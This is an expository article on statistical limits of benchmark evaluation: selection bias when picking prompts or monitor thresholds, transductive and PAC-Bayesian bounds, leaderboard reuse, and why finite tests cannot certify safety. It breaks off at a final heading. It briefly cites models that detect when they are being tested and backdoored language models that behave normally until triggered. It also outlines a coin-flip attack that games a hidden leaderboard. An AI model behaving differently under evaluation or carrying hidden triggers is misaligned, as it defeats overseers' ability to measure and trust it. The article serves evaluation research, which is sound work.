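Suppose the evaluator has 100 versions of a system prompt. She runs the model with each of them on the same 200 questions, drawn at random from the pool of 1,000, and reports the prompt with the fewest failures. Suppose also that the model would fail exactly 100 of the 1,000 questions with every prompt, but on different questions, independently from prompt to prompt. Each prompt then produces 20 failures among the 200 on average, and 12 or fewer with probability 2%. The probability that at least one of the 100 prompts produces so few is 87%. The best prompt typically has about 11 failures, a scored error of 5.5%, and the exact 95% interval for that count ends just above 9%. Her interval therefore lies below the true pool error of 10% in 87% of repetitions.

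She drew the questions correctly, but she used the same questions to choose which prompt to report, so she tends to pick one whose failures happen to lie outside the sample. The same bias arises when a developer uses scored items to choose a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training), a scaffold (the software that lets a model call tools and work in several steps) or the threshold at which a monitor flags a response.

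### The transductive setting

Vladimir Vapnik formulated the general problem in a 1982 book. As Derbeko and colleagues describe it, a learner receives N arbitrary points and the labels of n of them, drawn at random without replacement. The learner uses those labels and the unlabelled points to choose a classification rule from a set of candidates. The aim is to bound the rule's error on the N − n points whose labels are still hidden. This is called transduction, as opposed to induction, where the learner wants a rule for points not yet seen.

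For a benchmark, the points are the items, the candidates are the prompts or checkpoints, and revealing a label means grading a response. A transductive bound limits the remainder error of the chosen candidate. Because the evaluator may choose a candidate for any reason, the bound has to hold for all of them at once. With probability of at least 95% over the draw, every candidate's remainder error, including the chosen one's, must lie within that candidate's interval.

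Even an infinite set of candidates can produce only finitely many patterns of results on a finite pool. A thousand pass-or-fail items allow at most 2^1000 patterns, and Derbeko and colleagues treat rules that agree on the whole pool as a single rule. The number of patterns is often far smaller. For example, a monitor that flags every response scoring above some threshold has infinitely many possible thresholds, but on 1,000 responses they produce at most 1,001 different sets of flags.

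Tang and Liu (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications*, call this protocol random splitting. They distinguish it from Vapnik's other protocol, random sampling, in which the items themselves come from a probability distribution. Vapnik proved that if a bound holds under random splitting for every possible pool, it also holds for the expected error when the items are i.i.d. Most later researchers therefore prove their theorems for a fixed list.

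### Sharing out the error probability

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it gives the simplest correction for choosing. If there are M candidates, the evaluator allows each interval an error probability of α/M instead of α, so that all M intervals hold together with probability of at least 1 − α. Serfling's half-width for pool error becomes

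√( (1 − (n−1)/N) · (log(2/α) + log M) / (2n) )

Choosing among M candidates widens the bound through the added log M term. With 200 of 1,000 questions scored and 95% confidence, the half-width for pool error is 8.6 points for one candidate and 12.9 points for 100. For remainder error, it is 10.7 and 16.1 points. The half-width grows slowly as more candidates are added, reaching 16.1 points for pool error with 10,000 candidates and 18.7 points with a million.

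The same correction applies to the exact hypergeometric interval. With 100 prompts, the evaluator excludes a value of the pool error only if one of its tail probabilities is at most 0.025%, instead of 2.5%. For the prompt with 11 failures, this raises the upper limit from just above 9% to about 12.5%, which covers the true error of 10%. Serfling's inequality gives an upper limit of 18.4% for the same prompt, so the exact interval is still much tighter.

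The shares need not be equal. Derbeko and colleagues give each candidate h a weight p(h), with the weights summing to one, and replace log M by log(1/p(h)). An evaluator who expects to keep her default prompt could give it half the weight and divide the other half equally among 99 alternatives. The half-width is then 9.4 points if she keeps the default and 13.4 points if she switches. For the monitor, equal weights on the 1,001 sets of flags give a half-width of 14.6 points, however finely she tunes the threshold.

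She can also avoid the extra width of simultaneous bounds by choosing a prompt first and then drawing new questions from the remaining 800. Because the prompt is fixed before this draw, the intervals for a fixed model apply to those 800 questions. Simultaneous bounds are useful when she cannot make a second draw or has already used all her graded items.

### A PAC-Bayesian bound

The union bound requires the evaluator to pick one candidate from a countable list. PAC-Bayesian bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, also work for continuous families, such as the weights of a neural network, and for choices spread over several candidates. These bounds use two probability distributions over the candidates. The evaluator fixes the prior P before the draw. The posterior Q is any distribution she chooses after seeing the scores.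 If she picks a single prompt, Q gives it probability 1. Neither distribution has to express a belief, and Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule.

Let R(h) be the pool error of candidate h and r(h) its scored error, and let R(Q) and r(Q) be the averages of these under Q. The difficulty is that Q depends on the draw. A change of measure removes that dependence. For any function g of the candidates,

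average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log( average of e^g under P )

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To prove this, write the average of e^g under P as an average under Q of e^g · P/Q. Since the logarithm is concave, the logarithm of this average is at least the average under Q of g − log(Q/P), and the average of log(Q/P) under Q is KL(Q‖P).

Now take g(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. The next step is a moment bound for one fixed candidate. Serfling's proof shows that, averaged over all possible draws,

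average of e^(λ(R(h) − r(h))) ≤ e^(γλ²/(8n)), with γ = 1 − (n−1)/N

This is the only step that depends on sampling without replacement. The same bound holds after averaging over the candidates under P, because P does not depend on the draw and so the order of the two averages does not matter. The average of e^g under P is therefore a random number that depends only on the draw, and its expected value is at most e^(γλ²/(8n)).

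By Markov's inequality, that number is more than 1/α times this limit with probability at most α. Otherwise, the change of measure gives λ(R(Q) − r(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/α) + γλ²/(8n). Dividing by λ inverts this into a bound on pool error:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/α)) / λ + γλ/(8n)

The unlucky event of probability α does not involve Q, so the inequality holds for every Q at once, including one chosen because of the scores. If the evaluator knows the divergence in advance, she can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest:

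R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( γ · (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/α)) / (2n) )

If each of the M candidates has prior probability 1/M and Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is log M and the PAC-Bayesian bound is exactly the one-sided union bound with Serfling's inequality. With only one candidate, the divergence is zero and the bound reduces to Serfling's inequality for a fixed model. PAC-Bayesian theory therefore does not improve on a direct interval when the model is fixed in advance.

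The theory helps when Q is spread out. Suppose the evaluator deploys a system that answers each request with a prompt picked at random from the best 50 of her 100. The divergence falls from 4.6 for a single chosen prompt to log(100/50), or 0.69, and the one-sided margin falls from 12.3 points to 8.6. But the bound applies to the average error of the 50 prompts, which is usually higher than the error of the best one.

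If the divergence is not known beforehand, the evaluator has to pay a little more. Derbeko and colleagues follow McAllester in measuring the gap by the divergence between the scored error and the pool error, which removes the need to fix λ but adds log n. Their limit for remainder error is

r(Q) + (N/(N−n)) · ( √( 2·r(Q)·B/(n−1) ) + 2B/(n−1) ), with B = KL(Q‖P) + log(n/α)

When the chosen candidate has no failures, the square-root term is zero and the rest of the bound shrinks like 1/n, faster than Serfling's 1/√n. This advantage doesn't appear at the size of the running example. With a scored error of 10% and one candidate, the formula limits remainder error to 31.8%, while the one-sided Serfling bound gives 19.7%. With 100 candidates, the limits are 40.4% and 25.4%.

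Derbeko and colleagues derive another bound by counting samples directly. It still converges when only one item is left unscored, provided the chosen candidate has no failures. But it adds 7·log(N + 1), which is 48 here, to B. For one candidate with a 10% scored error, this limits remainder error to 94%. In their plots, the bound based on Serfling's inequality was clearly better when the remainder was at least as large as the scored sample, and the counting bound was better when only a few items were left unscored.

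Later papers improved these bounds. *PAC-Bayesian Theory for Transductive Learning* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2014) proposed a family of transductive bounds, some adapted from the inductive setting and others new. Tang and Liu say these bounds improve on those of Derbeko and colleagues but need strong assumptions about the loss and about the numbers of labelled and unlabelled points. Tang and Liu's own PAC-Bayesian bounds require only a bounded loss.

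### What the prior may depend on

The derivation requires a prior that does not depend on which items the evaluator drew, but the prior may depend on anything else about the pool, including the text of all 1,000 questions and the model's ungraded answers to them. This is impossible in induction because the test points are unknown. Derbeko and colleagues consider this freedom the main advantage of the PAC-Bayesian approach in transduction, and use it to build priors from clusters of the unlabelled points.

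In *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, Catoni (2006) states the condition as a symmetry. He arranges the items in rows, each with one labelled item and k unlabelled ones, and requires the prior to stay the same when the items in any row are rotated. A prior that gives more weight to short prompts, or to prompts whose answers are consistent across the pool, meets this requirement. A prior that gives more weight to prompts with few failures on the labelled items does not, because rotating a row changes which item is labelled.

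Ungraded answers are useful when running the model is cheap and grading is expensive. If the 100 prompts produce only 30 different sets of answers to the 1,000 questions, the evaluator can count 30 candidates instead of 100, and the half-width falls from 12.9 to 11.9 points. More usefully, Catoni observes that the pool errors of two candidates can differ by at most the share of items on which their answers differ, which the evaluator can measure without grading anything.

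Suppose her default prompt, fixed before the draw, produces 20 failures among the 200 questions. The exact interval for its pool error has an upper limit of 14.5%. If her chosen prompt and the default give different answers on only 30 of the 1,000 questions, the chosen prompt's pool error is at most 3 points higher than the default's, so its upper limit is 17.5%. This limit holds however many prompts she tried and however she chose among them. The method requires a grader that gives identical answers identical grades. It is of little use for long free-form answers, because almost every response differs.

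A prompt written after the draw is harder to handle, because the bound covers it only if the prior already gave it some probability. To ensure this, the evaluator can fix a code for possible edits before the draw and give each edit a prior probability of 2^(−b), where b is its length in bits. For a 50-bit edit, the negative log of the prior probability is 50·log 2, or 34.7, and the half-width is 27.7 points. With a sample of 200, freely rewriting the prompt in response to failures quickly makes the bound too wide to be useful.

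Tang and Liu measure dependence on the draw directly. Their quantity is the mutual information I between the chosen candidate and the random order of the items, which is zero if the choice ignores the draw and at most log M if there are M candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected gap between remainder error and scored error is at most about

√( I · N / (2n(N − n)) )

For 100 candidates this is at most 12 points. In the opening example the gap is about 5.6 points, since a prompt with 11 failures among the 200 questions has 89 among the other 800. If the evaluator nearly always keeps the default and her choice carries only 0.1 units of information (in natural logarithms), the limit is 1.8 points. These limits apply to an average over many draws. Tang and Liu's version for a single draw replaces I by I/α and changes some constants. For I = log 100 at 95% confidence, it is vacuous.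 They acknowledge that the mutual information is also hard to compute.

### Complexity instead of a count

When the family includes all possible weights of a network, log M is infinite, so the evaluator has to count the distinct patterns of answers the candidates can produce on the pool instead. The classical tool for this is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size d of the largest set of items on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. On N items, a family of dimension d produces at most (eN/d)^d patterns, so the term that replaces log M is at most d·log(eN/d).

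Vapnik's transductive bound uses exact hypergeometric tails instead of a simplifying inequality. For each possible number of failures in the pool, a computer calculates the probability of a given gap between remainder error and scored error, and keeps the largest. It then finds the smallest gap for which this largest probability is within the candidate's share of α. Derbeko and colleagues call the result rather tight but hard to interpret, so they looked for explicit formulas.

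Catoni gives an example with 1,000 labelled items, a training error of 20% and 99% confidence. For a single rule fixed in advance, his bound on the expected error is 24.0%. For a rule chosen from a family of VC dimension 10, with 1,000 further items to be predicted, the bound on the error on those items is 53.9%, and a refinement lowers it to 50.3%. Both are above the 50% error of a coin flip. A VC dimension of 10 is tiny by the standards of modern models, but with 2,000 items in total, the term in the bound that accounts for choosing the rule is 63, the same as for a choice among about 2 × 10^27 separate candidates. The bound drops to 40.9% when there are 15 to 17 times as many unlabelled items as labelled ones.

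Transductive Rademacher complexity, introduced by El-Yaniv and Pechyony, depends on how the candidates behave on the actual pool, unlike VC dimension. Each item is randomly assigned +1, −1 or 0, and we find the candidate whose losses best match these values. The complexity is a scaled average of that best match over many random assignments. A family of candidates that can match random values can also match chance features of the draw. For a single fixed candidate, the average is zero.

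Localized bounds refine this further by measuring the complexity only of candidates close to the best. A sensible developer chooses a candidate with a low error rate, so the bound need not allow for fluctuations in the error rates of bad candidates. Low-error candidates also have low variance, so localized bounds can shrink like 1/n where ordinary ones shrink like 1/√n. They limit the excess risk, which is how much worse the chosen candidate is on the unscored items than the best candidate would have been.

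Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft applied localization to transductive learning in 2014, but their excess-risk bound contains factors of N/n and N/(N − n), so it can fail to converge when one part of the pool is much smaller than the other. Yingzhen Yang has since removed these factors in stages. *A New Concentration Inequality for Sampling Without Replacement* (Yang, 2025) gives a bound of the same form as the best inductive bounds, but only when one part of the pool is far larger than the square of the other. A 2026 revision of *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023) covers every split but adds a logarithmic factor. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) removes the logarithmic factor.

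The newest proof uses a random walk that repeatedly swaps one scored item with one unscored item. The walk keeps both parts at their original sizes, so the proof can handle the dependence between them directly, without comparing the draw with independent sampling. For a family of VC dimension d, if some candidate makes no errors on the pool and the remainder is at least as large as the scored sample, the bound on remainder error is of order d·log(en/d)/n.

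Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz proved in 2016 that, even when a perfect candidate exists, no method of choosing can guarantee an expected remainder error below (d − 1)/(16n) for every pool. This minimax lower bound concerns the quality of the choice, not the width of an interval. With d = 10 and n = 200, it is 0.28%, while Yang's upper bound is 20% times an unspecified constant. The two formulas differ only by a logarithmic factor as n grows, but that is little help in comparing them at n = 200.

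### Rates and constants

The constants can be tested on the easiest case, a single model fixed in advance, which needs no correction for model selection. Suppose that the model's error on the full pool of 1,000 items is 10% and that the evaluator scores 500 of them. Under a normal approximation, the error on the remaining 500 items exceeds the error on the scored items by at most 1.645 · √(0.09 · (1/500 + 1/500)), or 3.1 points, at 95% confidence.

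Yang's new concentration inequality holds for a whole family, but for one candidate its complexity terms vanish. The remaining deviation is

√219 · √(0.1 · x/500) + (16 + √219/2) · x/500, with x = log 20

The two terms are 36.2 and 14.0 points, so the total is 50.2 points. The table compares this with older bounds for the same case.

| Bound | Largest excess of remainder error over scored error |
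|---|---|
| Normal calculation | 3.1 points (approximate) |
| Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft, using the variance | 7.0 points |
| Serfling | 7.7 points |
| Yang, local complexity | 50.2 points |
| El-Yaniv and Pechyony, Rademacher complexity | 52.9 points |

For Tolstikhin and colleagues, the table uses one of their concentration inequalities, as Yang restates it, rather than their excess-risk bound. The inequality uses the known variance of 0.09. Most of El-Yaniv and Pechyony's 52.9 points comes from a term that has a constant of about 5 and remains even when the complexity is zero. Tang and Liu give the same constant when they state the theorem.

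The constants grow when Yang turns the concentration inequality into a bound for all candidates at once. One term of that bound is at least 1,799·log(1/α) divided by the size of the scored sample or the remainder, whichever is smaller. At 95% confidence, this term stays above 100% until both parts have about 5,400 items, regardless of the family of candidates, so the bound is vacuous for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

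Yang's aim was theoretical, to show that transductive learning can match the rate of inductive learning for every split, and the theorems' constants follow from a proof that had to cover every bounded family. For an evaluator with a few hundred graded items who can list her candidates, the exact hypergeometric interval with a union bound is the best of the methods here. If she cannot list them, she should look for a prior that concentrates on few behaviours, or for fresh items.

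### Repeated use of the same items

The number of candidates is hard to establish for a widely used benchmark, because many developers test on it, most do not report their failed attempts, and each new attempt depends on earlier scores. The order of testing does not affect the bound if every candidate comes from a list fixed before the items were drawn, but a prompt that someone writes in response to a score was not on such a list.

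A union bound can still cover every prompt a developer might have written. Suppose a benchmark's host keeps a random 200 of the 1,000 items hidden and tells a developer how many of them each submission fails. Each count can take 201 values, so if the counts so far determine her next submission, 100 rounds can lead to about 201^99 different candidates. The natural log of that number, which enters the bound, is about 525. The half-width is then 103 points, so the interval excludes no error rate. With 100 candidates listed in advance, the half-width was 12.9 points.

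Part of that loss is real. Blum and Hardt described a simple attack in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on competition leaderboards. Suppose the items are true-or-false questions, and the attacker submits 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Whenever a sheet gets less than half of the hidden items right, the attacker reverses all its answers. A majority vote of the 100 sheets then gets about 71% of the 200 hidden items right, but only 50% of the other 800. The attacker uses one bit from each score, whether to reverse the sheet, so there are 2^100 possible votes and the union bound gives a half-width of 38 points. The actual gap between scored error and pool error is about 17 points.

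Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reveals less about the hidden items. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With margins of 5 points, the published error rate can take 21 values and never rises. This reduces the number of possible candidates over 100 rounds to about e^53 and the half-width to 34 points, so a hidden set of 200 items is still too small. With 2,000 of 10,000 items hidden, the half-width would be 10.7 points. Blum and Hardt's theorem assumes i.i.d. items and bounds the error of the published best score by a multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions.

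Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The analyst works freely on a training set and asks questions of a holdout set through an algorithm. If the two sets give similar answers, the algorithm returns the training answer. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a very large number of questions. The method's guarantee also assumes i.i.d. data.

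All these methods assume that part of the pool is hidden from developers, but on most public language model benchmarks, developers score every item. Choosing the best of 1,000 checkpoints then does not bias the estimate of pool error, because that error is measured on the whole pool. Selection can bias only estimates of error on items outside the pool. A transductive bound cannot limit this bias, because no random draw separates those items from the ones developers used.

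Kaggle competitions come closer to the transductive setting, since organisers typically divide the test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two in more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images by the procedure used for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, which they attributed to somewhat harder images rather than to years of test set reuse, but the models kept nearly the same order. Neither study involved language models.

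One reason the effects are so mild is that competing models tend to fail on the same items. Suppose that, in the opening example, all 100 prompts fail on the same 90 questions and each fails on 10 more of its own. Only those 10 can make one prompt's scored error differ from another's. On average, 2 of them are among the 200 scored questions, but the prompt with the lowest scored error will almost certainly have none. Selection therefore lowers the scored error by about 1 point, compared with 4.5 points when the failures were unrelated. The union bound is 12.9 points in both cases because it doesn't account for the overlap.

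For candidates that do not depend on earlier scores, a rough upper limit on M is enough, since raising M from 100 to a million adds only 5.8 points to the half-width. But counting published models can greatly understate M. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, before releasing Llama 4. For a fixed sample of 200 questions, 27 candidates listed in advance would raise the half-width from 8.6 to 11.8 points. If the developer wrote later variants in response to earlier scores, counting the variants would no longer be enough.

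## Proofs of what a finite test cannot show

The guarantees so far all rest on the evaluator's random choice of items. Without that choice she has only arithmetic. Suppose that she has a pool of 10,000 items and scores the 500 that cost least to run, and that the model passes all of them. The other 9,500 could contain no failures or 9,500 failures, so the pool error is anywhere from 0% to 95%. With k failures among n scored items out of N, the general range is

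k/N to (k + N − n)/N

The range of possible failure rates for the pool is as wide as the unscored share of the pool, whatever the model's results. If the 500 items had been drawn at random, finding no failures among them would have shown with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 58 items in the pool, or 0.58%.

Economists call such limits worst-case bounds because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, they assume nothing and so include every value consistent with the data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the approach to Charles Manski, who applied it in 1989 to surveys with missing answers. The width of the bounds there is also the missing share, so a larger survey with the same rate of non-response does not narrow them. Scoring more items from a finite pool does reduce the missing share, but another 500 conveniently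 chosen items would only narrow the range from 95 points to 90.

Assumptions about the unscored items can further narrow the range of possible pool error rates. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* treats unsampled units as missing data and limits how far their average may lie from the sampled average. If the evaluator assumes that the error rate of the 9,500 items is at most 5 points above that of the 500, the pool error is at most 4.75%. To claim a pool error below 1%, she must justify a limit of about 1 point, and she can't do that from the scores. If she draws the 500 at random, she doesn't need such a limit, because she can calculate how rarely a large gap would occur in even the least favourable pool. A large gap is still possible, however, and by the paper's definition the values consistent with her data still run from 0% to 95%.

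She might instead assume a limit on how uneven the selection was. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) starts from a method by Aronow and Lee that lets each unit's unknown chance of selection vary between two fixed extremes. Suppose a sample of 200 items has 20 failures, and no item was more than three times as likely as any other to enter it. If the failures were the unlikely items, each gets three times the weight of a pass, and the estimated error is 60/240, or 25%. If the passes were the unlikely ones, it is 20/560, or 3.6%. The error estimate therefore ranges from 3.6% to 25%, before allowing for chance. The method doesn't help when the model passes every sampled item, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. It also excludes items that had no chance of selection, such as those too expensive to run. Miratrix and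 colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the outcomes have a symmetric or otherwise regular distribution, which may suit exam marks but not pass-or-fail results.

### Errors that appear only in use

Even a properly random sample from the pool may be uninformative about performance outside it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then used by a customer in a snowy region, who meets snow on nearly every trip.

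Let t be the share of test inputs that involve snow and u the larger share in use. Two models behave identically without snow, but in snow the error rate of one is higher by L. Their error rates in use then differ by uL. An evaluator who draws n test inputs independently meets no snow with probability (1 − t)^n. In that case her records would look the same for both models, so any estimate she makes is off by at least uL/2 for one of them. Srivastava proves that, for the less favourable of the two models, the average absolute error of any estimate is at least

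(uL/4) · (1 − t)^n

Suppose that snow occurs in 1 test in 1,000 but on half of the trips in use, and that one model always fails in snow while the other never fails. With 500 tests, the evaluator has a 61% chance of seeing no snow, and the bound is 7.6 percentage points. She needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing snow at least once. If snow never occurs in the tests (t = 0), the bound is 12.5 points for every n. A slightly sharper argument doubles both bounds.

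A fixed benchmark with no snowy items has t = 0. Scoring every item removes the sampling error but not the 12.5 points. This can happen even when the model is not deceptive, although Srivastava also considers models that detect when someone is testing them.

The bound assumes that the evaluator takes whatever inputs the test distribution supplies, but an evaluator who thinks of snow can write tests that include it. For evaluators who choose their own inputs, Srivastava scatters the dangerous inputs at random, so that every query has the same probability t of hitting one. The dangerous inputs are then, on average, just as rare in use, and the bound is at most tL/4, or 0.025 points in the example. The large errors therefore require both a shift between testing and use and an evaluator who doesn't know which inputs to test.

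### Claims about a family of tasks

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines more generally which claims a finite test can support. A task consists of a probability distribution over items and a judge that scores the model's outputs. A task family contains every task that the claim covers. Addition, for example, is a family with one task for each pair of numbers. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model's scores are distributed on each task in the family, such as the list of its error rates or the highest of them. A protocol succeeds if, for every model in a given class, the protocol's estimate of the capability is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator knows the whole family in advance and may choose each item based on earlier results.

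Their first results concern m environments, such as m groups of users with different requests. If the environments are unrelated, estimating the error rate in each one to within ε takes at least some constant times m/ε² samples. To prove this, they give each environment a single question, which the model fails with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, depending on a separate coin toss. An estimate within ε identifies which probability was chosen. Telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, and attempts at one question give no information about the others. With 20 environments and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, m/ε² is 8,000. Estimating only the error rate in the worst environment takes a sample of the same order, because the evaluator doesn't know which environment that is.

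Fewer samples are enough when the environments overlap. The evaluator draws items from one distribution q and reuses them for every environment. If an item z has probability p(z) in an environment and q(z) in her sample, she multiplies its score by p(z)/q(z). The weighted average is then correct on average for that environment, but large weights make it noisy. The χ² divergence measures how uneven they are:

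χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

The χ²-radius V is the largest divergence of any of the m environments from q, when the evaluator chooses q to minimize that largest value. No weighted score has a variance above 1 + V. The protocol splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, which limits the effect of a few very large weights. It needs on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² samples.

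Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions and each of 20 user groups asks a different half of them, each question equally often. If the evaluator samples uniformly from the pool, each group's weights are 2 for the questions it asks and 0 for the rest, so its divergence is 1 and 1 + V is at most 2. If each group instead asks only its own 50 questions, the weights are 20 and 0, 1 + V is 20, and sharing the sample saves nothing.

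Wu, Sima and Szpankowski use overlapping half-pools to prove that the factor log m is necessary even when V is at most 1. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable if no environment gives vastly more weight than q to very rare inputs. Without this condition, V can overstate the difficulty. For example, if an environment gives 0.1% of its weight to inputs that make up a billionth of q, its divergence is about 1,000, but those inputs can change its error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Whether the lower bound holds without the condition is an open problem.

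Because the evaluator draws from q herself, this guarantee applies to a fixed pool without assuming anything about where the questions came from. She can estimate the error rate for any stated mix of the 1,000 questions. But q must give some probability to every input that occurs in an environment, so if users ask questions outside the pool, reweighting the pool's questions cannot represent them.

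### Proving that a model never fails

A claim that a model makes no errors, or at most a certain number, is harder to support than a claim about its average error. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show this with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that here take b bits as input and return 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes T queries and must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. If T · (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the 2^b possible inputs, no method can do this with probability 2/3 for every circuit, even if the circuits are small.

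The proof treats each input as a whole number. A coin toss decides whether the circuit never fails or fails on a run of 2M + 1 consecutive numbers that starts at a random place. T queries hit the run with probability at most 1/4. Otherwise the evaluator sees only passes, as she would with the perfect circuit. Any number of failures she then reports is off by more than M for at least one of the two circuits, because their failure counts differ by 2M + 1. Overall, she is off by more than M with probability at least 3/8. The faulty circuit can be small because it only has to check whether a number lies between two limits. An evaluator can therefore make far more queries than the circuit has gates and still miss the fault.

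There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit inputs, and a million queries cannot settle whether a circuit fails on none of these inputs or on about 275,000 of them, which is 1 in 4 million. If the million queries were a random sample without failures, the rule of three would limit the error rate to 3 in a million. In general, for T queries, the proof uses failure rates of up to 1/(4T), while random sampling excludes rates above about 3/T, so the two results are compatible. Testing can show that a failure rate is low but not that it is zero. That difference matters a great deal if an attacker can search for the inputs that fail, but hardly at all if users enter numbers at random.

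The result also depends on the class of models. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski point out that it does not hold for parity functions, which output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. Twenty such tests would all miss it about one time in a million. An evaluator who knew a model had to belong to such a class could certify it with few tests.

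### Worst cases and trained models

These theorems show that there is a faulty model the test cannot distinguish from a sound one. They do not show that ordinary training produces such a model, or how often. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar results for neural networks and transformers but do not prove them. People can build such models on purpose. Srivastava cites research on backdoored language models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input.

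Ordinary models were less accurate on the recreated ImageNet set, but their ranking hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report the same pattern on other new image datasets. They also report that the more accurate models lost less accuracy on the recreated set. The ranking was more stable than the theorems guarantee, since they allow it to change arbitrarily in the worst case. For a safety claim, however, the error rate itself usually matters more than the ranking, and it rose on the new data.

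The theorems show that test results alone cannot establish a limit on errors on untested inputs that holds for every possible model. Such a limit requires a further premise, either about the model or about how tested and untested inputs are related. Four premises about that relation are common in the theoretical literature, and each is problematic for curated benchmarks.

### Assumptions that link old items to new ones

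If the old and new items are exchangeable, the benchmark is in effect a random sample from the combined list, and the intervals for a fixed model apply. If a model fails 100 of 1,000 benchmark questions, its error rate on 1,000 new, exchangeable questions would be within about 2.6 percentage points of 10%, at 95% confidence. But benchmark authors rarely choose items in a way that supports the assumption of exchangeability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks and found that only 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and a further 27.0% took some from them. Even carefully imitating how the original items were chosen may not make new items exchangeable with them, as the recreated ImageNet showed. Authors can ensure exchangeability by writing 2,000 questions,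 shuffling them and publishing half, but it then holds only for those 2,000.

A weaker premise is that the density ratio is bounded, meaning that no input is more than B times as common in use as in the source of the test items. The model's error rate in use is then at most B times its error rate on that source. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) discusses such ratios together with covariate shift, the assumption that the inputs change in frequency but their correct answers do not. In the snow example, B is 500. After 2,996 random tests without a failure, the evaluator can bound the error rate on the source at 0.1%. The bound on the error rate in use is then 50%, which equals the actual rate for the model that fails whenever it snows.

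Theorists have studied such shifts mostly for the problem of training a good classifier for the new inputs. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) finds that learning remains feasible when the ratio is bounded but could easily require orders of magnitude more data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes proofs that learning can fail under covariate shift even when certain measures of the difference between the old and new data are small. Scoring a fixed model is easier, but curated items come from no known distribution, so the evaluator cannot calculate B. She could compare the shares of broad categories, such as chemistry and programming, in the benchmark and in user requests. But she would then have to assume that benchmark questions and user requests in the same category have the same error rate, which is the original problem again within each category.

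Smoothness is the premise that similar inputs give similar results. If the error rate changes by at most c per unit of distance, and every input in use lies within distance r of a scored item, then the error rate is at most c · r higher on the inputs in use than on the scored items. To apply this bound to a benchmark, the evaluator needs a measure of distance that matches what affects the model. She also needs a value for c. Without one, measuring how far red-team prompts lie from user traffic, for instance, gives no bound. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that slight corruptions of images sharply reduce the accuracy of image classifiers, which is a reason for caution about assuming smoothness. The evaluator can estimate the error rate on rewordings by listing them and scoring a random sample, but the estimate covers only the rewordings in that new pool.

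The last premise is a known rule that generates the items. A template for adding two three-digit numbers, for example, produces 900 × 900 = 810,000 questions. An evaluator who scores a random sample of them can use the methods for a fixed pool to bound the error rate on all of them. A new question from the template is an item in that pool she has not yet scored. This premise is the most secure of the four, but the bound does not cover word problems or four-digit numbers, and most curated benchmarks have no such rule.

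### Memorised items

Any of these premises can be false if a model trained on benchmark questions, even if the questions were drawn at random. Suppose a model would get 20% of unseen questions wrong but has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions in the pool. It gets 140 of the other 700 wrong, so its pool error is 14%. If it had memorised all 1,000 answers, its pool error would be zero.

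Both figures are true, and a random sample still estimates them correctly, but the model's error rate on new questions remains 20%. It could equally be 100%, since a table containing only the 1,000 answers would also have a pool error of zero. This is Srivastava's construction with questions "not on the list" in place of snow. Such questions never occur in the test but make up nearly all of what users send. Having the test questions in its training data is enough to make a model behave this way, even if nobody designed it to.

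Memorisation breaks exchangeability because the old questions have influenced the model and the new ones have not. Splitting the questions at random before publication can reveal it. Suppose the authors published 500 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and kept the rest private. If a model had a pool error of 10% and publication made no difference to it, its error rates on the two halves would differ by more than 3.7 points in only about 5% of splits. An error rate of 0% on the published half and 20% on the private half would therefore be strong evidence of memorisation, or at least of training that favoured the published questions. The 20% is also the better estimate of the model's error rate on unseen questions of the same kind.

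### From a score to a claim

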